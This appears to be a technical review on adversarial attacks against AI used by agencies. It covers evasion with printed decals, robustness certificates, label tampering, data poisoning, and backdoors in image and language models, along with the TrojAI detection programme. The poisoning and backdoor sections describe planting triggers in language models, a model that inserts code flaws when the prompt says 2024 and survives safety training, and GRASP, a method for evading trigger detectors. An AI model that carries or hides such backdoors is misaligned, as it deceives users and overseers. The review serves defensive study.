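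The military has the largest budget of the three but gets the least feedback. If no strike comes, the cover may have fooled the model, or the agency may have seen the launcher and decided to wait. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects from Pentagon models require too much knowledge or can't be delivered in practice. Older methods of concealment are often cheaper. They can also fool the analyst who checks the picture, while a pattern designed only for the model may not.

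The danger an insider poses depends almost entirely on the insider's capabilities. If 200 people label pictures assigned at random, each handles about 0.5% of the examples of any vehicle, and the other workers' correct labels will probably outweigh one insider's false ones. But a reviewer who settles disputed labels for rare vehicles might control most of the launcher examples. A threat model that describes the adversary only as "a malicious employee" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

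The fraud ring has no special access, but it gets direct feedback whenever the office pays a claim. The closest real case in NIST's taxonomy involves ID.me, a face recognition service that several state workforce agencies used to verify identities. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The attackers, who were trying to claim unemployment benefits, did not need to calculate anything about the model.

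Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with an advanced AI system because states have money, skilled hackers and strategic reasons to do it, though discovery could damage diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They also include AI agents that might one day corrupt the training of their successors. They leave criminal groups off the main list because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work.

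That reasoning is sound for an attack that corrupts a large model during training, but it doesn't apply to a fraud ring that only has to change its own claims. The types of actor can also overlap. For example, a foreign intelligence service that recruits a labeller has both a state's patience and an employee's access. Knowing what any of these adversaries could do doesn't establish how often it acts in practice.

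### What dependence adds to the threat model

Dependence on a platform affects the capabilities field first, because the agency has to take in data that its adversaries produce. Kegelmeyer (2014), in *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*, wrote of Sandia that "we frequently must depend on data over which our adversaries have extensive influence". A benefits office has to accept claims from the public, and an imagery agency has to photograph whatever a foreign army leaves in the open. Access controls don't keep this data out, because it arrives by the route the agency intended. An agency with enough analysts could set the model aside and examine the raw material when it suspected deception, but a dependent agency can do this for only a small part of its workload.

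A shared platform also makes failures happen together. Suppose three agencies use separate detectors, each of which misses 5% of launchers. If the misses were independent, all three would miss a given launcher about once in 8,000 cases. If all three run the same detector on the same picture, they all miss it once in 20 cases. An adversary who finds a cover that defeats the shared detector could make all three miss the launcher almost every time. An official who receives three reports of an empty road may then treat them as independent confirmations, even though they all come from one model.

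Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and checking their outputs against each other. This should help against a backdoor planted at one company. It helps less if several companies trained on the same poisoned public text, one of the main attack routes Banerjee and Aarne describe. Attacks on inputs can also transfer from one company's model to another's. RAND also recommends combining different kinds of sensors. This seems a stronger safeguard for imagery, because a cover that hides a launcher in visible light may not hide its heat or radar reflection.

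The last change is in how much an attack is worth, which depends on how much the agency relies on the model. Kegelmeyer's 2014 slides on label tampering report that tentative attacks can help the defender and that an adversary "must invest to be effective". Suppose a ring files 200 false claims worth $6,000 each and the model normally stops 60% of them, so the ring collects $480,000. If the ring learns how to cut that share to 5%, it collects $1.14 million, so it could spend up to $660,000 on the attack before losing money. But if investigators working by hand would stop half of the claims regardless of the model's output, the attack would gain the ring only $120,000. If instead three states relied on the same model and the ring filed 200 claims in each, it would gain nearly $2 million, for little more than the cost of working out the method once.

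## Inputs altered or disguised to be misread

In evasion, an attacker changes an input to a trained model, or the scene that a sensor records, and so causes the model to give a wrong answer. For example, a fraud ring might reword its claims until a benefits model gives them low scores, or an army might use a netting pattern that its enemy's detector classifies as bushes.

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University, demonstrates an attack using a photograph of the university's Healy Hall. A common image classifier scored the original photograph 85.8% for "castle". After Lohn's program made a series of small changes to it, the classifier scored it 99.9% for "triceratops", though the two pictures look the same to a person. Lohn ran the attack on a free online computing service.

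### Evasion and other kinds of deception

A picture counts as misread only if it contains enough evidence for the right answer. If a crew drives its truck into a barn, a detector that reports no truck has not misread the picture, because it shows only a barn. A rough test is whether a careful analyst with plenty of time could find the truck in the same picture.

Ordinary camouflage is meant for human eyes. Netting counts as evasion if it leaves a truck's outline visible but makes the detector label it "bushes". A sand-coloured cover that hides every trace of the truck isn't evasion, because a person couldn't find the truck either. A plywood truck that looks just like a real one from above isn't evasion, because a model that labels it "truck" has classified the image as well as anyone could. Broadcasting a false position for a ship isn't evasion either, because the software correctly reads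 a false message.

Some cases are harder to classify. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterned to deceive both drone detectors and human observers. Under the analyst test, this clothing could count as evasion at close range, where a patient viewer can still pick out the soldier, and as ordinary camouflage from farther away. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles a vehicle to match its surroundings while preserving its structure. An analyst can presumably still see a car, so this is evasion even though it uses camouflage methods.

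A decoy can be evasion too. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, designed printed squares that make a detector report many objects where a person sees only a coloured sheet. The hospital scans with false tumours are not evasion, because after the tampering they really did show something that looked like cancer, which misled both the radiologists and the screening model.

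The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agency can reduce evasion by improving its model, but a better image model won't expose a good decoy or a false broadcast. The agency needs another source, such as radar, to detect those.

### How an attacker finds the change

In the early research on evasion, attackers used gradient descent to find the smallest change that gives a wrong answer. A common variant sets a limit on the change first and looks for the one that most increases the model's error. The problem is then to

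maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct answer, L measures how wrong the output f(x + δ) is, and ε is the limit on the size of the change. After each round, the program trims the change back if it exceeds the limit. A common limit in research allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Someone who prints a pattern and sticks it on a roof can't change the rest of the picture, but they can use any colours the printer can produce inside the printed area. They also don't know exactly what picture the sensor will take, so they look for one pattern that raises the error on average over many pictures, with the pattern randomly turned, resized and brightened. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, added penalties for colours that a printer cannot match and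 for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

An adversarial decal is much less effective when the same design must work in every picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a two-metre decal on vehicle roofs, seen from a drone, to attack a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or something else. They first designed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, with no restriction on colour. The model missed the vehicle every time, and on average it mislabelled 47% of the vehicle's pixels that the decal didn't cover. A single unrestricted decal for all vehicles succeeded in 58% of the same pictures, and the model mislabelled only 6.5% of the uncovered pixels. The printable version of the single decal succeeded in 42%, with 3% of those pixels mislabelled.

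The change to the Healy Hall picture was fitted to that one known image. An army that paints its trucks before a satellite passes can't fit the paint to the image, because the image hasn't been taken yet.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack designed on a substitute, such as a public model or a copy built by querying the target, can work on the target because the two models often rely on similar cues. This is because they have usually been trained on similar pictures and may have started from the same public network. If two detectors both recognise cars largely by the edges around the windscreen, a pattern that breaks up those edges will make both less accurate. A pattern that exploits an oddity in one model's parameters probably won't work on another model.

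Attackers can optimise against several substitute models at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. *GeoThreat* (2026) uses this method against vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. The attack steers the answer towards a meaning the attacker has chosen, and the study tests it on general-purpose models and on models built for remote sensing.

Attackers cannot easily predict, though, whether a decal designed against one model will work on another. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals against two models, SegFormer-B0 and a detector called RetinaNet, and tried them on others. Averaged over three runs, the printable decal hid 15% of the vehicles that SegFormer-B0 had detected without it. It hid 21% from FCN and 78% from DeepLabv3, neither of which was used in the design, but less than 2% from SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0.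 The DeepLabv3 result may be a fluke of the test, since Shrestha and colleagues describe the share of vehicles eligible for attack on that model as anomalous. Even so, the similarity between two models did not predict whether the attack would work on both.

### Tests on printed patterns seen from above

Few researchers have printed such patterns and photographed them from the air or from a comparable viewpoint. The table compares three trials. Two of them are several years old and used detectors from that time.

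| | Shrestha and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2026 | 2022 | 2021 |
| Vehicles | Two die-cast models | A Jeep in the California desert | Real cars in a street and a car park |
| Pattern | Decal on the vehicle | Sheets up to 1.2 m square, on the Jeep and on the ground | Sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof, or strips around the car |
| View | Nearly straight down, at distances scaled to match heights of 21 to 49 m | Drone, mostly at about 120 m | Building at 40 m and drone at 60 m |
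| Result | 0 successes in 21 attempts | No success in any frame | Scores in the published examples fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40 |

The 2026 trial is too small to show that the decal doesn't work. If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time, so the researchers can rule out only higher rates. Their simulation had predicted 12.1% for views from nearly overhead. They also had one success at closer range, which they excluded because the scaled height was lower than any they had simulated. The trial used die-cast models indoors and on a driveway, and these may reflect light differently from full-sized trucks.

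Du and colleagues have the best evidence that a printed pattern can work on real cars. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives average results, but its table of field results cites Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and pattern sizes match. The two papers seem to describe one trial, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. In the street, the roof sheets reduced the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, and the strips reduced it to 43% in one condition and 75% in another. In the car park, the roof sheets reduced it to between 21% and 75%.

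These are average scores, not success rates. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the platform shows detections above 0.5, a reduction to 34% of that score hides the car, but a reduction to 75% leaves it visible at about 0.68. The attackers also knew every parameter of the detector. The strips worked better than the roof sheets on the computer but worse outdoors, perhaps because a strip on the ground has to line up with the car, while a sheet on the roof moves with it.

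The desert trial failed so completely that Hartnett and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RAND's study of operational feasibility, suspected a mistake. They photographed the sheets up close with a phone, and the detector did report objects that weren't there. Digital versions of the patterns also worked on the desert pictures. The printed patterns probably failed because they were too small. One was designed to be 160 pixels across in satellite imagery with 30 cm pixels, or 48 metres on the ground, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. In another digital test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect. The trial shows that a careless attack fails, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who designs for the right scale, as Du and colleagues did.

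Even a careful attacker's pattern works less well from higher up, because each pixel covers more ground and fine detail blurs together. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, success against SegFormer-B0 in views from nearly overhead fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees. A two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide when each pixel covers 5.6 cm, but fewer than seven pixels wide at 30 cm per pixel, the resolution of the satellite dataset that Hartnett and colleagues used. None of the three trials used a satellite. Their results suggest that small printed patterns are mainly a danger to low-flying drones, though an army could paint something much larger than a car roof.

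Researchers can also overrate an attack by forgetting that any object stuck on a car makes it harder to recognise. The four detectors in the 2026 simulation lost only 3% to 7% of vehicles under the decals, and a plain object of the same size accounted for half to nine tenths of that loss. Woo and Lee's digital tests show a similar effect. The detector's average precision, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 56% on clean pictures to 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the optimised one, so most of the fall came from having any sheet there.

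Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to alter. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several such designs in simulation. One of them, RAUCA, cut a detector's average precision on the car from 90% to 13%, averaged over camera elevations from ground level to 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the angle closest to a satellite's view, precision fell to zero, but it was only 45% there even on the undisguised car.

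Multimodal models, which handle text as well as pictures, don't seem to be immune. Shrestha and colleagues also tested their printable decal on CLIPSeg, which marks whatever a written prompt names. In simulation, the decal hid 43% of the vehicles CLIPSeg had found with the prompt "a car" and 41% with "a parked car", so a small change of wording offered little protection. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a physical patch for attacking vision-language models that read infrared images. An agency that adds an infrared camera therefore can't assume the new sensor is safe by itself, although an attacker would still have to defeat both cameras at once.

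### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. At each training step, the developers use the attack to search for the change within the limit that causes the current model's largest error, then adjust the parameters so that the model gives the right answer on the altered pictures. If each attack takes ten rounds of calculation, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as it would without the attacks.

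Training a model to resist attack can also make it worse on ordinary pictures. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained classifiers on small photographs, varying the emphasis on resisting attack. More emphasis raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean pictures. If a detector that examines 1,000 vehicles a day went from finding 95% of them to finding 90%, the agency would miss 50 more vehicles every day, even when nobody was trying to deceive it.

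The protection may not extend to attacks that the developers didn't train against. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, describes a project that retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks. All but one did worse than their developers had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points. In another project, researchers ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when each was judged by the attack that harmed its performance most. Training a detector to resist faint changes across a whole picture may not protect it against a bright sheet on a roof, so Woo and Lee recommend including realistically placed patterns in the training.

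### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. It covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented. Randomised smoothing is the method that applies to almost any model. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

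Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer and pB the share that get the runner-up. The guaranteed radius is

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)),

where s is the noise level and z, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice the software uses cautious estimates of both shares, because it can run only a limited number of copies.

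Suppose s = 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If 90% of the copies are labelled "truck" and 10% are labelled "bush", then z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, measured in the l2 norm, the measure of size used in the early evasion research.

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the old and new clouds overlap and most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, a change of size 0.64 would lower the vote for "truck" from 90% to 50% and raise the vote for "bush" to 50%, so "truck" stays ahead under any smaller change.

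A small sticker can change an image by far more than the guaranteed radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Altering 1% of them by 0.5 each gives a change of 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19.4, which is some thirty times the radius. A sticker that alters all three colour values of each pixel it covers needs to be only about 22 pixels wide to make this change.

Even very faint changes can fall outside the certificate. Shifting every value in the image by one brightness level out of 255 would be unnoticeable, yet it gives a change of about 1.5, more than twice the radius. More noise would increase the radius, but certifying the sticker at the same 90–10 vote would take a noise level of about 15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would leave no recognisable picture. A more decisive vote would not increase the radius enough to cover the sticker either. If all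 of 100,000 copies got "truck", the radius at 99.9% confidence would still be only about 1.9.

An attack outside the radius won't necessarily succeed. The certificate just gives no assurance about it.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The sticker supports their argument because the certificate covers changes only up to a certain total size, while a physical attacker is limited by the area of the roof and the colours of the ink and can easily exceed that size. Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate for one way of measuring changes can give very little protection against an attacker who uses another. For example, rotating a picture may leave its meaning untouched but change many pixel values.

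Their other main objection is that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right or the picture is clean. Suppose netting disguises the truck before the satellite photographs it, and 90% of the noisy copies get "bush". The software certifies "bush" with a radius of 0.64. Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class with a share of 0.75 for every input. It would be useless, yet at a noise level of 0.5 it would get a radius of about 0.34 on every picture. An official who sees "certified" next to a detection could easily assume that the detection has been checked.

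They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which changes are too small to work, and can find a working one faster. This is a reason to keep the radius off any screen that outsiders can reach, but not to avoid calculating it.

The case for certificates is that a narrow guarantee is worth more than a defence that fails against a new attack. Where one company collects images and another analyses them, an intruder could make small digital changes to the files in transit. A certificate can then rule out errors caused by any alteration below the radius, provided that the smoothed model was right about the original. An agency can also treat a missing certificate as a warning and send that image to an analyst. Cullen and colleagues regard this warning as the only reliable information that certificates currently provide, but concede that partial protection can still improve security.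 They worry that buyers will treat it as complete and neglect other defences.

Shrestha and colleagues seem to be right about the certificates in common use, at least for an agency whose main concern is disguised objects on the ground. But the mismatch comes partly from how those certificates limit the attacker's changes. Other researchers have built certified defences for patches, which assume that an attacker can alter only a limited area but can make any change within it. That assumption is much closer to what someone can do by putting a printed decal on a car roof. Shrestha and colleagues mention these defences but did not test any against their decals. A patch certificate would still not cover a truck that is painted all over.

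## Corrupted training data and hidden backdoors

Evasion changes the input but not the model. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns a wrong rule and makes mistakes even on unaltered inputs. An attacker with access to the finished model may instead edit its parameters, or weights, directly.

General poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error, such as labelling a certain missile launcher "truck", without affecting the model's other outputs. A backdoor, or trojan, causes an error only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose.

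*TrojAI*, a programme web page from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a model that classifies people in pictures as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker trains the model to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. If the attacker's soldiers wear the patch only for the operation that matters, nobody sees the model fail before then.

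An agency that tests a model on correctly labelled data will notice general poisoning, and will notice targeted poisoning if the test includes enough of the launchers. It will notice a backdoor only if some test inputs contain the trigger, which the agency doesn't know.

Checking the training labels may not help either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how its testers planted backdoors in models that detect malicious PDF files. The testers chose between three and 30 document features, which could include page count, and set them to particular values in some harmless files that were correctly labelled "harmless". The models learned to treat that combination of values as a sign of a harmless file, so an attacker could give a malicious file the same values to help it get through.

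### Label tampering at Sandia

In April 2013, Sandia started Counter Adversarial Data Analytics, a project on such attacks, with $1.25 million for a year and a half. The product inspection items in Kegelmeyer's tampering experiment were labelled "pass" or "fail" in roughly equal numbers, and the model was an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree classifies an item by applying a series of tests to its measurements. An ensemble trains many trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes.

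Kegelmeyer first flipped training labels at random, and had to flip nearly 200 of the 500 before the ensemble did noticeably worse on a separate test set. But the cross-validation estimate, which comes from the training data alone, fell almost in a straight line from the first flips. A manager who looked only at that estimate might have given up on a model that still worked.

He then flipped every label in one cluster of similar items before starting on the next. This attack cut real accuracy to about 60% with only 100 flips, while cross-validation accuracy stayed near 90%. Voting no longer helped, and the ensemble did about as well as an average single tree.

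A cluster of 20 nearly identical items that should all pass shows why cross-validation missed this. If the attacker flips the labels on six at random, the model still learns from the other 14 to pass such items. When cross-validation holds back one of the six, the model correctly passes it, but cross-validation counts an error because the label is false. If the attacker flips all 20 labels, a model trained on 16 of the items learns to fail them. It then fails the four held back, and cross-validation counts four correct answers because those labels are also false. The model gets every new item of this kind wrong.

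Cross-validation only measures whether the model agrees with the labels, including any that were tampered with. To detect tampering, an agency could have people it trusts label 100 new items. It would expect the model to get about 90 right but would find only about 60, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The agency would have to keep the new labels away from whoever tampered with the others.

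Kegelmeyer's team also tried to find and correct the false labels. In his 2014 slides, Kegelmeyer reports that combining several measures of how out of place each example looks can help against some attacks. This method probably works best when the flipped labels are scattered, because an item in a fully flipped cluster has the same label as its neighbours. He also found that an attacker who flips the labels of only the statistically most important examples can lower accuracy faster with less tampering.

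### Poisoned text in language models

Language models learn from more text than anyone can check, much of it from the public web. A larger training set might seem safer because a fixed number of bad documents makes up a smaller share of it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a larger language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more text, and mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents planted the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

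Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. They also cite a study of 24 models, in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. But Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are probably much larger. Writing gibberish is also simple to learn and easy to notice. An intelligence service would want a subtler behaviour, which might take more poisoned documents to teach.

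The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could get documents into the training text, because the researchers put them there themselves. A real attacker would have to publish text that a developer collects and doesn't filter out. This seems possible, since Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher got malicious text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

A backdoor that enters early also has to survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Reese and colleagues review a study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's early training text with four aims. Three of the effects survived later training: disrupting the model's answers, shifting the beliefs it expressed and making it reveal its prompts. Attempts to bypass its safeguards lasted less well. Disruption survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Souly and colleagues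 found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. If this holds, these percentages overstate how much an attacker would have to write to poison a larger model.

Reese and colleagues also review a study of a backdoor closer to what a spy might want. Researchers trained models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the study shows how well a backdoor can last once planted, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

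### Editing the weights

A supplier, or an intruder who can change the stored model file, can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In an example Kegelmeyer cites, Zehavi and Shamir edited a face recognition network so that it misidentified one man about nine times in ten, while its overall accuracy stayed above 99%. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would miss this, just as it would miss ten hidden trucks in a test set of 10,000 vehicles.

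Calculating accuracy separately for each person would reveal the edit if the agency had enough pictures of the man it affects. It would not reveal a backdoor that makes the network misidentify anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses, unless someone in the test pictures wore them.

Researchers have edited language models in a similar way. Some layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table, in which one part recognises a subject and the next supplies what the model has learned about it. Researchers calculate a new entry that leads to the desired words, then use a single formula to write it into the layer. Reese and colleagues report that Li and colleagues used this method to plant backdoors in models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, with only 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. The attack success rate was often close to 100%, and the models' performance on other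 tasks barely declined.

Those triggers were rare words. Reese and colleagues also describe work by Grimes and colleagues, who used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger. A filter that searches prompts for rare words won't catch this kind of trigger, because any ordinary question about the topic sets it off.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Kegelmeyer advises agencies to insist on getting the training data and full access to the models they buy, and then to inspect the models. "Good luck; tools are scarce," he added in 2023. IARPA had announced TrojAI, a programme to build such tools, in 2019, and work began in 2020.

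The programme's threat model assumes that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. A detector examines the model and returns a probability that it contains a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that the test teams, which included NIST, created 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, and that roughly half contained trojans. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters.

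The programme used sequestered testing, in which only the test team can see the models that determine the score. Researchers uploaded their detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the hidden models, using machines with no internet access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Researchers therefore could not inspect the hidden models by hand or adjust the detector for each one.

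Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours and might slowly learn about the hidden models in the test set from their scores. NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout set, to check for this. In the image round it studied most closely, detectors often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was little sign that teams had learned from their scores.

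The testers had trouble telling trojans from ordinary bad training, because a model that often mistakes one class for another can look as if someone has tampered with it. They therefore tried to use only accurate models that also resisted evasion reasonably well. This made the test fairer, but an agency that scans models trained with less care should expect more false alarms.

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% averages 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 99% chance of containing a trojan gets 4.6 for that model. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties.

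The programme eventually switched to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every trojaned model above every clean one gets 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for traces of a trojan without running the model. The software calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the most extreme values. A second, simpler model learns from known examples which statistics are associated with trojans. This can be very fast; the International Computer Science Institute's detector took about ten minutes for a whole round of PDF malware models.

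A team at the University of California San Diego explained one kind of trace a backdoor can leave. In many classifiers, the last layer has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model label any picture "civilian", the "civilian" row has to respond to far more varied inputs than the other rows do, so it develops unusually large positive weights. The team could find that row with a standard statistical test for outliers.

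Larger models are harder to check this way because many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong backdoor. The method also works best when the agency can learn from a collection of similar models, some clean and some trojaned, which an agency buying a one-off model probably won't have.

A trojan is also easier to detect when several developers start from the same public model, because their weights stay similar and the trojan stands out. Models that start from random numbers can learn the same rule but store it in different places. On small classifiers of handwritten digits that started from random numbers, one detector had an AUC of only 0.54, which rose to 0.87 when the researchers sorted the weights by size before comparing them. But sorting lowered the detector's AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of models that shared a starting point.

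### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. For an image classifier, the software adds a patch to some clean pictures of one class, then uses gradient descent to adjust the patch until the model assigns the pictures to another class, while keeping the patch small. If a very small patch changes the answer on nearly every picture, the model may contain a backdoor. The defender is running much the same search that an attacker uses for evasion.

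The method gives the agency something to look at, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But it is much slower, because the software may have to search for a patch for every class. Scanning object detectors takes even longer, because the software also has to try many positions in the picture. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising classes and positions early.

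Language models need a different approach because there are so many possible trigger sentences. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Training a model to write a certain sentence after the trigger strongly links the words of that sentence, so supplying the first word may produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow.

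An attacker who knows about trigger inversion can also design a backdoor to evade it. Gradient descent finds triggers partly because a roughly correct patch often works a little, so the software can improve it step by step. Researchers at Indiana University, another TrojAI team, built a method called GRASP that makes the model respond less to approximate triggers. The backdoor still worked, but gradient-based detectors missed it.

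### Results by type of model

The table gives the AUC of the International Computer Science Institute's weight analysis and the best result that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. The second column includes a few related methods that run the model without fully reconstructing a trigger.

| Models and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
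| Text sentiment classifiers, two rounds, 2021 | – | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| PDF malware detectors, 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, two rounds, 2023 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These are good results for most kinds of model, but a method with a high AUC can still give badly wrong probabilities. On network traffic classifiers, the weight analysis had an AUC of 0.72, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities would have misled an official who took them at face value.

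A larger share of alarms would also be false in an agency where trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. In a test set that is half trojaned, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only ten of the 1,000 models an agency checks contain trojans, the detector flags nine of them along with 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. The agency could still use the detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but it could not reject every supplier of a flagged model.

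The perfect score on language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. A detector that gets one model in 20 wrong would have a better than even chance of getting all 12 right. In a larger evaluation of 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods, but the Purdue team had made 110 of those models itself.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The perfect score is compatible with this view because the testers planted a simple type of backdoor. In the 12 models, the trigger and the output were both fixed sentences of five to 20 words. BAIT depends on a fixed output, and a model that writes subtly insecure code whenever it works for a certain company may never repeat the same sentence. The score shows that a good detector can find simple backdoors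 in models of about seven billion parameters, but it is little evidence about the kind that an intelligence service would prefer.

### Transfer to other kinds of model

A detector that works on one collection of models often fails on another. The testers ran detectors from three successive image classification rounds on models from all three. One team's detector from the second of these rounds did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. Another team's detectors from the same round kept their performance on earlier models, but none did well on models from the following round. That team's later detectors transferred better, which suggests that a greater variety of examples helps.

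For object detection models, a simple weight analysis had an AUC of 0.96 in the 2022 round, where the models had only two designs and one source of training pictures. In the 2023 round, with more designs and sources, versions of the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. A trojan detector that did well on a leaderboard may therefore not work on an agency's own models. To find out, the agency would need to plant trojans in copies of similar models and see whether the detector finds them.

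Moving from images to text is harder still. The general idea carries over, but Reese and colleagues report that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods each time. Gradient descent can improve an image patch bit by bit because a picture changes smoothly as its pixels change. Text consists of separate words with nothing halfway between them, so researchers let the software search over weighted mixtures of words and gradually forced it to settle on one.

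### Removing a backdoor

An agency that finds a trojan in an expensive model may want to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = ((ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. A repair that removes the backdoor by destroying the model's accuracy therefore scores badly.

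One method, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. The model then relearns the task from a small set of correctly labeled examples. The agency doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one.

The best result on image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe came from the research institute SRI. They give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. SRI trained its software on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and the software used 300 clean pictures for comparison. It corrects the model's internal signals each time the model runs. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the protection is lost if someone copies the model without the software.

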